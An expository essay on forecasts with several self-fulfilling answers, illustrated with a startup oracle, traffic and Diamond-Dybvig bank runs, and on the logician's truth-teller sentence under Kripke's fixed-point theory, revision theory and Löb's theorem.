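# Forecasts with several self-fulfilling answers and the truth-teller sentence

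## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people hear it and act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who gave the idea its usual name in 1948, illustrated it with a bank run, and the same pattern occurs in markets and elections. Less attention has gone to questions on which two opposite forecasts would each come true if announced. On such a question, a forecaster could know everything about how people will react and still not know which answer to give. Logicians' truth-teller sentence, "This sentence is true", seems to pose the same problem, because one can consistently call it either true or false.

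Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives an example of such a forecast. A founder asks an "oracle" (an AI system that only answers questions, though it could also be a trusted consultant), "Will my startup succeed?" Hearing yes may encourage the founder enough that the startup succeeds, and hearing no may discourage the founder enough that it fails, so either answer could turn out to be correct. If the oracle instead gives a probability of success, both 90 per cent and 10 per cent could be right.

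Let p be the announced forecast and f(p) the outcome that would follow the announcement. The function f is the response function. For a yes-or-no event such as the startup's success, p is a probability between 0 and 1, and f(p) is the probability that the event would have once people had heard p. The forecast is correct when f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. The response function gives the outcome that would follow each forecast the forecaster might announce, but in a one-off case she can announce only one.

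A question has as many correct forecasts as f has fixed points, which can be none, one or several. Suppose drivers hear a forecast of the chance of a jam on the main road. If the figure is below one half, they take the road anyway and a jam has probability 0.8. If it is one half or more, enough of them take another route that the probability drops to 0.2. No forecast is correct here, because the resulting probability is always on the other side of one half from the figure announced. The question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow has one fixed point, because f(p) is practically 1 whatever anyone announces, and the startup question has several.

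### The question of 1954

People suspected that public forecasts of social events must fail before there was mathematics to analyze the problem. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that invalidated it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1998) contrasts weather forecasts, which do not affect the weather, with price forecasts. If producers expect a large price rise, they invest and produce more, and the extra supply keeps the price from rising as far as they expected.

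Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, turned the suspicion into a mathematical question. They called a prediction private if it has no effect on events and public if people hear it and may react. Suppose a forecaster can predict correctly in private and knows how people form expectations and act on them. They asked whether she can publish a forecast that changes what people do and still be right. They concluded that she can if the predicted quantity lies between finite bounds and f is continuous, which means roughly that a small change in the announcement changes the outcome only slightly. Herbert Simon reached the same answer that year for election forecasts, which may draw voters to either the predicted winner or the predicted loser.

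For a single probability, the proof needs only a drawing, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit to Simon. The drawing is a square, with the announced p running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting f(p) running from 0 to 1 up the side. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the announcement. The graph of f starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If the graph has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 somewhere. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead.

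Critics have challenged the proof's assumptions rather than its reasoning. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, collects several objections to continuity. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values. Pollsters round their figures, so voters react to 43 per cent when the forecast was 42.8752. Shoppers who would pay $39.99 balk at $40. These objections are correct, but they affect some probability forecasts more than others. The ten-voter objection applies to a forecast of vote share but not to a forecast of the probability of winning, which can vary smoothly even though votes come in whole numbers. Also, only a downward jump can remove the fixed point, as in the traffic example. If a higher forecast never leads to a lower outcome, f has a fixed point however often it jumps, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski's that Heitzig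 uses for another purpose. The startup example meets this condition, as do most cases in which people follow the forecast, so doubts about continuity matter much less for them than for forecasts that people react against.

Other limits concern what the forecaster has to know. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of an exchange economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that f depends on how far people believe the forecaster. Each degree of trust has its own curve and its own correct forecast, so a forecaster who misjudges the trust may never find the correct forecast even when it exists.

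*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can learn well-calibrated forecasts from observed responses, even where f jumps, provided that it may randomise. In the traffic example, a forecaster could toss a coin each day to choose between announcing one half and announcing a slightly lower figure. Jams would then occur on half of the days, which matches the average announcement. But for anyone who can tell the two figures apart, each announcement is wrong by about 30 percentage points, so these forecasts are "correct" in a weaker sense than the one used in 1954.

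### One correct forecast or several

Continuity guarantees at least one correct forecast, but the line in the pencil argument can meet the diagonal more than once, so there may be several. Whether there are depends on how steeply the outcome responds to the announcement.

If a and b are two fixed points of f, with b the larger, then the outcome equals the announcement at both. As the announcement rises from a to b, the outcome therefore also rises by b − a, so the average slope of f between them is exactly 1. This cannot happen if the slope is below 1 everywhere, so in that case f has only one fixed point. Several fixed points require a slope above 1 somewhere, unless the slope is exactly 1 all the way from a to b, in which case every value in between is also correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives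 a version that also covers forecasts over more than two outcomes. If f shrinks every difference between announcements by at least some constant factor, then exactly one forecast is correct, by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

A forecast can strongly influence its outcome and still have one correct value. Suppose that a price would rise by 12 per cent if nobody expected a rise, and that each point of expected rise draws out enough extra supply to lower the actual rise by half a point. A forecast of p per cent, if believed, then produces a rise of f(p) = 12 − p/2 per cent. A forecast of 12 would defeat itself, since the price would rise by only 6 per cent. Only a forecast of 8 would be correct. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that for most self-defeating forecasts, at least one other forecast would have been right.

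The case where the slope is exactly 1 shows how much the existence of several correct forecasts depends on people following one another. Palacio-Vera divides the population into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers choosing between two routes, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, any level of participation she announces comes about. If people instead respond by half to every announcement, so that an announced participation of 7/8 produces 7/16, the slope is 1/2 and the only correct forecast is zero.

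### The startup curve

Heitzig supplies a formula for the startup:

f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The last factor sets the ends of the curve at f(0) = 0.05 and f(1) = 0.95, so a founder who hears that failure is certain still has a one in twenty chance of success. The curve rises throughout. It starts above the diagonal, crosses below it at 0.1, crosses back above it at 0.8 and crosses below it again at 0.9. Any continuous curve that crosses from above the diagonal to below it at both 0.1 and 0.9 must cross back somewhere between them, so the two opposite answers require a third, which the yes-or-no form of the question hides.

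Every other announcement is wrong, but by at most about 9 percentage points. If the founder hears 50 per cent, for example, the probability of success is about 41.7 per cent. Nobody could tell from a single startup's result whether the forecast had been one of the correct ones.

Suppose the forecaster revises repeatedly, each time announcing the probability that her last announcement would have produced. Starting from 0.5, her forecasts run 0.417, 0.325, 0.241, 0.179, 0.141, and approach 0.1. Starting from 1, they run 0.95, 0.933, 0.923, and approach 0.9. They move slowly away from 0.8, downward from 0.79 and upward from 0.81. A fixed point is stable if repeated revision from nearby forecasts leads back to it, and unstable if it leads away. The basin of a stable fixed point is the set of starting forecasts that lead to it. On this curve, the unstable point at 0.8 separates the basin of 0.1,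 below it, from the basin of 0.9, above it. Engineers run the same kind of loop when they retrain a predictive model on data that its own predictions have shaped.

Each round of re-forecasting multiplies a small error by roughly the slope at the fixed point, so the slope shows whether nearby forecasts move toward that point or away from it. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so each round cuts the error by about half. At 0.9 it is about 0.79, so the error shrinks more slowly. At 0.8 it is about 1.17, so the error grows by about a sixth each round.

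Where the slope is negative, successive forecasts fall on alternate sides of the fixed point. In the price example, with slope −1/2, they run 12, 6, 9, 7.5, 8.25 and converge to 8. At slope −1 the swings never shrink, as Palacio-Vera finds for a population of hermits who always correct their last error in full. Below −1 the swings grow. A forecast can therefore be the only correct one and still be unstable. A slope below 1 everywhere is enough for uniqueness, but stability also requires a slope above −1 at the fixed point.

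An unstable fixed point is as correct as a stable one. If the forecaster announces 0.8 once and the founder believes it, the probability of success is 0.8, so the forecast is exactly as accurate as 0.1 or 0.9 would have been. The unstable forecast has no tolerance for error, but that matters only where someone forecasts repeatedly or people keep revising their beliefs. Even there, requiring stability still leaves two of the startup's three answers.

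### What makes a forecast self-fulfilling

It is better to call a fixed point self-fulfilling only when the announcement affects the outcome, that is, when some other announcement would have led to a different one. Oesterheld and colleagues call any fixed point self-fulfilling. That does no harm in their paper, which asks when a forecaster has an incentive to report her real beliefs, but it includes the forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is correct whether or not anyone announces it. The narrower definition excludes that forecast, because its response function is flat, and includes the price forecast of 8 per cent. If a question has two or more fixed points, such as f(0.1) = 0.1 and f(0.9) = 0.9, all of them are self-fulfilling in this sense, because the outcome varies with what the forecaster says.

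Philosophers of science have defined such forecasts in other ways. On an account that Harel traces to Romanos, Vetterling and Kopec, a prediction is "reflexive" if the way its author disseminates it is a cause of its coming out true or false. Harel gives a counterexample. A scientist publishes a prediction of the number of newspaper reports about scientific articles. Editors find the prediction newsworthy and report it without forming any view about the figure, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. Publication makes the prediction true, although nobody believes it or acts on its content. The flat-curve test also excludes this case, without referring to belief, because the editors would have run the same stories whatever number the scientist had printed.

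Harel's definition requires more than that test. It applies to a theory together with the predictions that people deduce from it. The theory is self-fulfilling if its prediction for one period was false but its prediction of the same quantity for another period was true. The people concerned must also have believed the second prediction, and their belief must explain a reaction that was enough to make the prediction true. A scientist can compare the periods by looking up whether the theory's predictions held before people came to believe it, whereas Buck's 1963 account depends on what would have happened had the prediction stayed private, which nobody can observe.

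But that definition excludes one-off forecasts like the startup's, which have no earlier period to compare. (Harel also works with predictions that are plainly true or false, though he allows that one could restate the condition in probabilities.) Only the hypothetical comparison is available for the startup, and Heitzig's model includes it. A founder who gets no usable answer succeeds with probability 0.4, so each of the three correct forecasts would change the odds. The response function is entirely hypothetical, and it has to be, because the claim that a question has several correct forecasts is about announcements that nobody makes.

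Harel concludes that self-fulfilling reactions pose no special problem for prediction and can only help with it. That is reasonable if the forecaster only wants to be right, since the startup curve gives her three forecasts that would be correct if she announced them. But she can't work out the founder's chances even if she knows f completely, because they depend on which of the three she announces.

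## The truth-teller sentence and why nothing settles it

Truth seems to obey a simple rule: "S" is true if and only if S. For example, "Snow is white" is true if snow is white and not otherwise. Logicians call this rule the T-schema, after Alfred Tarski. It works for ordinary sentences but causes problems for some sentences about their own truth.

The best known of these is the liar, "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then by the rule it is not true. If it is not true, then it meets the condition for being true, so it is true.

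The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", differs in that we can suppose it either true or false without contradiction. If we suppose it is true, the only condition for its truth is met, and if we suppose it is false, that condition fails. Applied to the truth-teller, the rule gives "This sentence is true if and only if it is true". This holds for any sentence, whether true or false, so it excludes neither value.

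A sentence can refer to itself without causing trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which is plainly false. One cannot always recognise a troublesome sentence by its form. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), Kripke imagines a man named Jones saying, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false". Normally one would check this by going through Nixon's assertions. But suppose one of them is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", the rest are evenly split between true and false, and Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. Then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false, even if neither man realises it. If Jones had said "true" instead of "false", the two remarks would behave like the truth-teller, since both could be true and both could be false.

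### Counting the consistent values

In *Truth and Dependence*, a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, Jiang (2025) treats this kind of reasoning as a function from the truth value assumed for a sentence to the value that follows by the rule. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the liar's function has f(1) = 0 and f(0) = 1, so it has no fixed point. The truth-teller's function has f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0, so it has two. Similarly, the traffic forecast had no correct value and the startup forecast had several.

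On this account, the rule is a condition that a truth value has to meet, and a condition may not pick out exactly one value. Jiang compares the rule to defining x as the number that satisfies x² = 4, which fails because both 2 and −2 satisfy the equation.

Some circular conditions do have only one answer, as in puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A claims that exactly one of the two islanders A and B is a knight, while B claims that they are the same kind. If both were knights, A's claim would be false. If both were knaves, B's claim would be true. If A were a knave and B a knight, B's claim would be false. The remaining possibility, that A is a knight and B a knave, is consistent. People enjoy such a puzzle because its function has exactly one fixed point. Jiang proposes that we call a sentence true only when 1 is the only value the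 rule allows it to have.

The number of fixed points depends on which truth values are available. Suppose that a sentence may also be neither true nor false, and that "S is true" and "S is false" both lack a truth value whenever S does. Then "This sentence is false", a common version of the liar, has a fixed point, "neither". But Billon (2018) points out in *Paradoxical hypodoxes* that the extra value does not reduce the number of fixed points for the truth-teller, which can still be either true or false.

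### Kripke's construction

Kripke's theory allows sentences to lack a truth value and gives a systematic way to find out which ones do. He asks us to imagine teaching the word "true" to someone who doesn't yet understand it. We tell her that she may assert that a sentence is true exactly when she may assert the sentence itself, and deny that it is true exactly when she may deny the sentence.

At first she applies the word "true" to nothing. She can still judge sentences that don't contain it, such as "Snow is white", and so she learns to call "Snow is white" true. She can then accept the sentence "'Snow is white' is true" and call that true as well. If a newspaper printed "Snow is white" on a certain day, she can also work out that some sentence in that day's paper is true.

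Kripke mainly uses the logician Stephen Kleene's rules for compound sentences. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise it has no value. "Not A" has no value if A has none. Under these rules, a sentence that has a value keeps it as other sentences receive theirs, so the set of decided sentences can only grow.

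Some sentences get a verdict only after infinitely many stages, such as the claim that every sentence in the series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true" and so on is true. To reach them, Kripke pools the results of all the finite stages and continues from there, pooling again whenever necessary. The process must eventually stop producing new verdicts, because it would otherwise run out of sentences. From then on, the sentences that the learner calls true are exactly the ones that her rules make true. This assignment is called the minimal fixed point, because nothing changes when the procedure is applied again, and every other fixed point keeps all its verdicts and adds more.

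The truth-teller never gets a value in this process. The learner could call it true only if it had been true at an earlier stage, and false only if it had been false at an earlier stage. It has no value at the start, so it gets none at the next stage or the one after that. Pooling the results of earlier stages doesn't help, since none of them includes a value for it. The liar gets no value for the same reason.

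Kripke defines a sentence as grounded if it has a truth value in the minimal fixed point. A grounded sentence may still be part of a circle. Suppose Nixon's aide Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. If Dean has also made a true statement about Watergate that doesn't mention truth or falsity, Nixon's assertion is false, whether or not Dean's assertion about Nixon is true. If everything else Nixon says about Watergate is false too, Dean's assertion is true, so facts from outside the circle settle both. Sentences can also be ungrounded without a circle. In an endless list in which each sentence is "The next sentence is true", all could be true or all could be false.

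The learner's instructions don't let her say that the truth-teller is not true. She may deny that a sentence is true only when she would deny the sentence itself, and she has no grounds to deny the truth-teller.

### Ungrounded but not arbitrary

The learner began with no verdicts about truth. If she had instead begun by calling the truth-teller true, it would still be true at the next stage, and the process would end at a larger fixed point in which it is true. If she had begun by calling it false, the process would end at a fixed point in which it is false. Kripke shows that any fixed point in which the truth-teller has no value can be extended to one in which it is true or to one in which it is false, and he concludes that giving it a value is "arbitrary". He defines a paradoxical sentence as one that has no value in any fixed point, and the liar is such a sentence.

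Some ungrounded sentences are neither paradoxical nor arbitrary. Walsh (2024), in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, discusses the example "This sentence is either true or not true". If it is true, then it is either true or not true, so supposing it true leads to no contradiction. If it were false, it would not be true, which would make it true. So it can be true but not false. The learner still never calls it true, because she would first have to settle one of its two halves, and both halves depend on the whole sentence.

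This sentence has only one possible truth value, but assigning such a value can still require an arbitrary choice. For example, "Either the truth-teller is true or it is not true" is also true in some fixed points and false in none. Under Kleene's rules, however, it can be true only if the truth-teller has a value, and that value has to be chosen arbitrarily. Kripke therefore calls a fixed point intrinsic if none of the truth values it assigns conflicts with those assigned by any other fixed point, and says that a sentence has an intrinsic truth value if it has a value in some intrinsic fixed point. Walsh's first sentence has an intrinsic truth value, but the either-or sentence does not.

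| Sentence | Value in the minimal fixed point | Values across all fixed points | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" | true | true in all | grounded |
| "This sentence is not true" | none | none in any | paradoxical |
| "This sentence is true" | none | true in some, false in some, none in others | ungrounded and arbitrary |
| "This sentence is either true or not true" | none | true in some, false in none | ungrounded but intrinsically true |
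| "Either the truth-teller is true or it is not true" | none | true in some, false in none | ungrounded and not intrinsic |

The largest intrinsic fixed point contains every verdict reachable without an arbitrary choice. The logician Melvin Fitting notes that the truth-teller has no value even there.

Which sentences are grounded also depends on how one handles missing truth values. Bas van Fraassen's method counts a sentence as true if it would be true however one filled the gaps, so the last two sentences in the table are true in its minimal fixed point. The truth-teller's indeterminacy doesn't come from Kleene's rules, because it is ungrounded on van Fraassen's method too. Filling its gap with "true" makes it true, and filling it with "false" makes it false.

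### Revising an assumed value

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap proposed a different treatment, the revision theory of truth, building on ideas that Gupta and Hans Herzberger had developed independently. One starts by assuming a truth value for every sentence, leaving no gaps, and works out which sentences would be true if that assumption were right. The result becomes the new assumption, and the process repeats. Forecasters who revise repeatedly do much the same with probabilities.

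If one first assumes that the liar is true, revision makes it false, then true, then false, without end. The truth-teller keeps whichever value one first assumes. Revision never corrects that initial guess, because the truth-teller is true at each step exactly when it was true at the previous one.

Revision does settle some circles that defeat Kripke's learner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) has an example with three sentences:

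- A: "B is true or C is true."
- B: "A is true."
- C: "A is not true."

Suppose all three sentences start out false. After one revision, only C is true. After two, A and C are true. After three, A and B are true and C is false, and nothing changes after that. Every other starting assumption leads to the same result within three revisions. Ordinary reasoning supports this result, since A is either true or not true, and either way one of B and C is true. In Kripke's minimal fixed point, all three sentences lack a value, because A can't get one until B or C has one, and neither B nor C can get one until A does.

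"This sentence is either true or not true" also comes out true after one revision, whatever one assumed. The truth-teller always settles on a value, but it differs from all of these because that value depends on the first assumption. The revision theory thus distinguishes the truth-teller's failure from that of the liar, which never settles, although both sentences lack a value in the minimal fixed point.

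### What is wrong with the truth-teller?

These theories agree on how the truth-teller behaves but leave open what kind of defect it has. Peter Eldridge-Smith coined the word "hypodox" for sentences and other things of this sort. In a paradox, accepted principles require incompatible answers, while in a hypodox they don't determine an answer. On his definition, quoted in *Set-Theoretic Hypodoxes and co-Russell's Paradox* (Šujan, 2024), one could consistently add a principle that made the answer yes, or a different principle that made it no, but nobody has justified either.

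This explains why philosophers have been able to defend so many verdicts. Billon lists some who hold that the truth-teller is true, some who hold that it is false and some who hold that it is neither. If a sentence is false unless something makes it true, for example, then the truth-teller is false. But one could equally say that a sentence is true unless something makes it false, and for the truth-teller the T-schema is compatible with both principles. Such a principle needs some support beyond the fact that it produces an answer.

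Šujan objects that the definition is too broad. Logicians call a statement independent of a set of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor refute it, and independent statements are common. A standard example of a hypodox is the question whether the set of all sets that are members of themselves is a member of itself. Very weak axioms for sets leave this open, but they also leave open whether the set of all one-membered sets is a member of itself, which nobody has classed as a hypodox. Under the usual axioms (ZF), no set is a member of itself, so the answer to the first question is no, but in at least one other set theory the answer is yes.

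The objection shows that "underdetermined" means little until one specifies the principles. It has less force against the truth-teller than against the example from set theory. When the axioms of arithmetic don't decide a statement about numbers, the numbers still exist, and the statement may be true of them even though no proof shows it. The truth-teller has no further subject matter that better principles might describe more fully.

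Billon argues that the truth-teller is a paradox, or very nearly one. We can define the truth-teller, t, as the sentence "t is true". A successful definition picks out exactly one thing. Billon takes a sentence to consist of a string of marks together with a truth value, so a definition that picks out one sentence has to pick out one truth value. But t only has to have the same truth value as "t is true", and it does whether it is true or false. The definition therefore seems to pick out two sentences, whereas the liar's definition seems to pick out none.

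Many bad definitions fail in these ways without troubling anyone. If we define a number c by c = c, every number qualifies, and we conclude only that we have not defined anything. Billon replies that we had no reason to expect that definition to succeed, whereas "t is true" is a grammatical sentence that we seem to understand. He admits that his argument needs a stronger premise than the liar paradox does. The liar paradox requires only that "s is false" always has the opposite value to s, but his argument requires the value of s to define the value of "s is true", not merely to equal it.

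The weak point is the assumption that a sentence includes its truth value. If a sentence is a string of words with a meaning, then "t is true" picks out one sentence, and whether that sentence is true is a separate question. Kripke introduces self-reference in much this way. He gives the name "Jack" to the string of marks "Jack is short" before anyone interprets it, and sees no vicious circle in this. Someone who takes this view can accept the definition of t and deny that it has to fix a truth value, which leaves open what else could fix it.

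Perhaps nothing else can settle whether the truth-teller is true. Many philosophers find it plausible that semantic facts, such as which sentences are true, depend entirely on non-semantic facts, such as the colour of snow and how people use words. This principle, called the supervenience of semantics, implies that two worlds cannot differ only in which sentences are true. Michael Kremer argued in 1988 that the truth-teller refutes it. Suppose two worlds are alike in every non-semantic respect, including how people use the word "true", but the truth-teller is true in one and false in the other. The T-schema holds in both worlds, so if that rule is all there is to the concept of truth, nothing excludes either world.

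One way to resist is to say that a single fixed point, presumably the minimal one, gives the correct interpretation of "true". The truth-teller would then be neither true nor false in both worlds, and supervenience would survive. Philip Kremer (2015), in *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth*, reports Michael Kremer's reply that choosing one fixed point goes beyond the idea that the rule exhausts the concept of truth. He adds that Kripke endorsed this reading in correspondence. In the 1975 paper, Kripke called the minimal fixed point probably the most natural model of our ordinary concept of truth, but he made no firm recommendation and doubted whether there was a definite fact about which fixed point natural language uses.

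Gupta and Belnap preserve supervenience in a different way. As Billon explains, they characterise the truth-teller by its behaviour under revision instead of by a single truth value. That behaviour is the same in both of Kremer's worlds, because the truth-teller would keep whatever value one first assumed. As a result, the theory no longer determines whether the truth-teller is true.

Supervenience, added as a premise, could also turn the truth-teller into a paradox if one found it as hard to give up as the T-schema. A pair of sentences shows how. The first is "The second sentence is not true" and the second is "The first sentence is not true". One can consistently be true and the other false, and nothing determines which. But the two sentences are exactly alike, so many people feel that they must have the same truth value. Adding that requirement produces a contradiction, since if both were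 true, neither would be, and if neither were true, both would be. People disagree over whether to call such cases paradoxes largely because they disagree over how firmly to hold principles like these.

### Sentences about their own provability

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that closely resembles the truth-teller. Kurt Gödel had shown how to code sentences as numbers, so that a statement of arithmetic can express a claim about which sentences a formal system proves. Gödel's example amounts to "This sentence is not provable". Henkin's amounts to "This sentence is provable", and he asked whether the system proves it or leaves it undecided.

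Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the system proves Henkin's sentence, H. Either answer seems possible at first, since H would be true if the system proved it and false if it didn't. But Löb's result follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that arithmetic does not prove H. Then we can add the negation of H as a new axiom without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that H is false, and therefore that arithmetic does not prove H. That is equivalent to the consistency of the enlarged system, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so arithmetic must prove H.

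The same reasoning gives Löb's general theorem, which says that if arithmetic proves "If S is provable, then S", it proves S. For H, this conditional holds by construction. Inferring S from "If S is true, then S" would be absurd, because that conditional holds for every sentence, including false ones.

The result depends on how one expresses provability. Georg Kreisel pointed this out in 1953 with two artificial examples, which Halbach (2021) reconstructs in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*. Each uses a sentence that attributes a certain property to itself. In the first, the property is being either provable or identical with that very sentence. The sentence is trivially provable, because it is identical with itself. In the second, the property is being provable and different from that very sentence, which makes the sentence trivially refutable. In both cases, the property belongs to exactly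 the provable sentences.

Halbach adds that the method used to obtain the self-reference also matters. Applying Gödel's standard method to Kreisel's second property produces a provable sentence. With the usual formulas for provability, these differences disappear, and every sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable.

Truth-tellers in arithmetic vary more. Tarski proved that arithmetic can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for limited classes of them. One such class, Σ₁, contains statements that at least one number has a given property that a computation can check. Another, Π₁, contains statements that every number has such a property. Each class has its own truth-tellers. In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic II*, Halbach and Visser (2014) continue an investigation of what it means for such a sentence to attribute a property to itself. Halbach reports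 that, with the natural definitions of truth and a coding that gives longer expressions larger numbers, arithmetic refutes the Σ₁ truth-teller and proves the Π₁ truth-teller. The same holds for the more complex classes Σₙ and Πₙ.

A Σ₁ sentence is true only if some number, called a witness, has the property the sentence describes. On the natural definition, a witness to the Σ₁ truth-teller would have to encode a smaller witness to the same sentence, which would have to encode a smaller one still. Whole numbers can't decrease for ever, so there is no witness and the sentence is false. A Π₁ sentence is false only if it has a counterexample. A counterexample to the Π₁ truth-teller would likewise require a smaller one, so there is none and the sentence is true.

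The natural Σ₁ truth-teller is refutable, but another definition of Σ₁ truth yields a provable one, even though both definitions apply to the same Σ₁ sentences. Vann McGee observed that a Σ₁ sentence is true exactly when a certain weak system of arithmetic proves it, and that ordinary arithmetic can establish this, so provability in the weak system can serve as a definition of Σ₁ truth. The truth-teller built from this definition is a Henkin sentence, which is provable by Löb's theorem. Halbach therefore doubts whether one can speak of "the" sentence of arithmetic that asserts its own truth.

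Lavinia Picollo has even given a formula for provability whose self-affirming sentence is neither provable nor refutable. But that sentence too is a statement about numbers, and once someone has specified the coding, the formula and the method of self-reference, the numbers determine whether it is true. None of these sentences contains the general word "true", so Kripke's learner would count them among those she could judge before learning the word. In the English truth-teller, "true" is the only predicate, and the rule for applying it leads back to the same sentence.

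## Bank runs: two opposite forecasts, each correct

The standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast is the Last National Bank, an invented bank in Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). One Wednesday in 1932, the bank is flourishing, but a rumour has spread that it is insolvent, meaning that its assets are worth less than it owes. By the end of Thursday, so many depositors have tried to withdraw their savings that the rumour has come true.

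Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. The word "false" fits the rumour of insolvency, because the bank was solvent at the time. It fits less well with the prediction that the bank would fail. Merton treats that prediction as false because the bank would have survived for many years without the rumour. But he writes that the bank's stability had depended on depositors' trust, so the prediction that it would survive could also come true only if people believed it.

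If a trusted official stopped a run by announcing that the bank would survive, the announcement would be the self-fulfilling prophecy on Merton's definition, because it started out false. Merton's label therefore depends on which prediction people believed first, even though both are fixed points of the response function.

### A sound bank that a forecast can ruin

In 1983 Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how a bank with good assets could either suffer a run or avoid one. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through a numerical example of their model. A hundred people each have 1 to invest. An investment yields 1 if its owner cashes it in early and 2 if the owner waits. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones, and a bank can't check whether someone who asks for money early really needs it.

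People who invest on their own get 1 if they are unlucky and 2 if they are lucky. A bank can narrow this gap by collecting the 100, investing it and offering each depositor a choice of 1.28 early or about 1.81 late. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank cashes in 32 of its investments to pay them. The other 68 grow to 136, which gives each of the remaining 75 depositors about 1.81. The average payment is slightly lower than when people invest alone (1.68 instead of 1.75), but cautious people prefer the bank's offer. If having c is worth 1 − 1/c to each of them, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, the bank raises the expected value from 0.375 to 0.391, the highest that any pair of payments it could afford would give.

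The same offer exposes the bank to a run. Suppose n depositors withdraw early. The bank has to cash in 1.28n of its investments, the rest double in value, and the depositors who waited share the proceeds. Each of them gets

2(100 − 1.28n) / (100 − n)

A patient depositor, one who doesn't need the money early, does better by waiting if this payment is more than 1.28. The two payments are equal when 200 − 2.56n = 128 − 1.28n, which gives n = 56.25. So waiting pays slightly more if 56 people withdraw, and slightly less if 57 do. If 79 try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money, because 79 × 1.28 is more than 100.

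Depositors have to decide at the same time, so each of them needs a forecast of n. If they all believe the same announced forecast, these are the results:

| Announced number of withdrawals | Payment for waiting if the forecast were right | Number who then try to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 | 25 |
| 40 | 1.63 | 25 |
| 56 | 1.29 | 25 |
| 57 | 1.26 | 100 |
| 70 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 99 | 0 | 100 |
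| 100 | nobody waits | 100 |

The graph of this response function is a step. It stays at 25 until the announcement passes 56, then jumps to 100 and remains there. The diagonal meets the graph at 25 and 100, so only those two forecasts are correct. Even a forecast of 99 is wrong, because all 100 depositors would then withdraw.

The forecast of 100 is the number of people who try to withdraw, since the bank can pay only the first 78 in full. In a run, the depositors get 100 in total, but they would have got 168 if the patient ones had waited. Even so, nobody makes a mistake by joining the run, because anyone who waits while the others withdraw will get nothing.

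The startup curve had a third correct forecast between the other two. Here the jump rules one out unless there are very many depositors. In that case, a forecast that exactly 56.25 per cent will withdraw makes waiting and withdrawing equally attractive to the patient depositors, so it would be correct if exactly five-twelfths of them then withdrew. But nothing leads them to divide in that proportion, and a slightly higher forecast would make them all withdraw, while a slightly lower one would make them all wait. The forecasts of 25 and 100 per cent are both stable, and one round of re-forecasting reaches one of them from any starting forecast other than 56.25 per cent.

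Diamond concludes that a run nobody expected can start only if almost everyone sees the same news and believes the others have seen it too. A newspaper story that the bank is doing badly could be enough even if many readers know it is wrong, because they may expect other people to act on it. A forecast of a run can therefore come true without convincing those readers that anything is wrong with the bank.

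The model doesn't determine which outcome will occur, or how likely each is. This leaves open why anyone would deposit money in such a bank, since people who were sure of a run would keep their money at home. Dybvig (2025) recalls in his Nobel lecture that the 1983 paper answered this by noting that the run could have a small probability. But that probability has to come from outside the model.

### Removing one of the correct forecasts

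Deposit insurance guarantees the promised payments however many people withdraw. A patient depositor who is sure of getting 1.81 by waiting has no reason to take 1.28 early, whatever the forecast. The upper part of the step drops to 25, so the response function becomes a flat line that meets the diagonal only once. The forecast that everyone will withdraw is therefore no longer correct.

This can happen even if the forecaster knows no more than before and depositors are just as nervous about one another. The forecast of 25 also stops being self-fulfilling, because 25 people would now withdraw no matter what she announced.

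Depositors have to believe the guarantee, and in Diamond's account a government can make it believable because it can raise taxes. If they do believe it, no run starts and the government never has to pay. A bank could get the same result without help by announcing that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask, because anyone who waits would then be sure of 1.81. But this works well only if the bank knows how many people will need their money. If the number might be 35, stopping after 25 withdrawals would leave ten people without money they need, while the guarantee would let all 35 withdraw.

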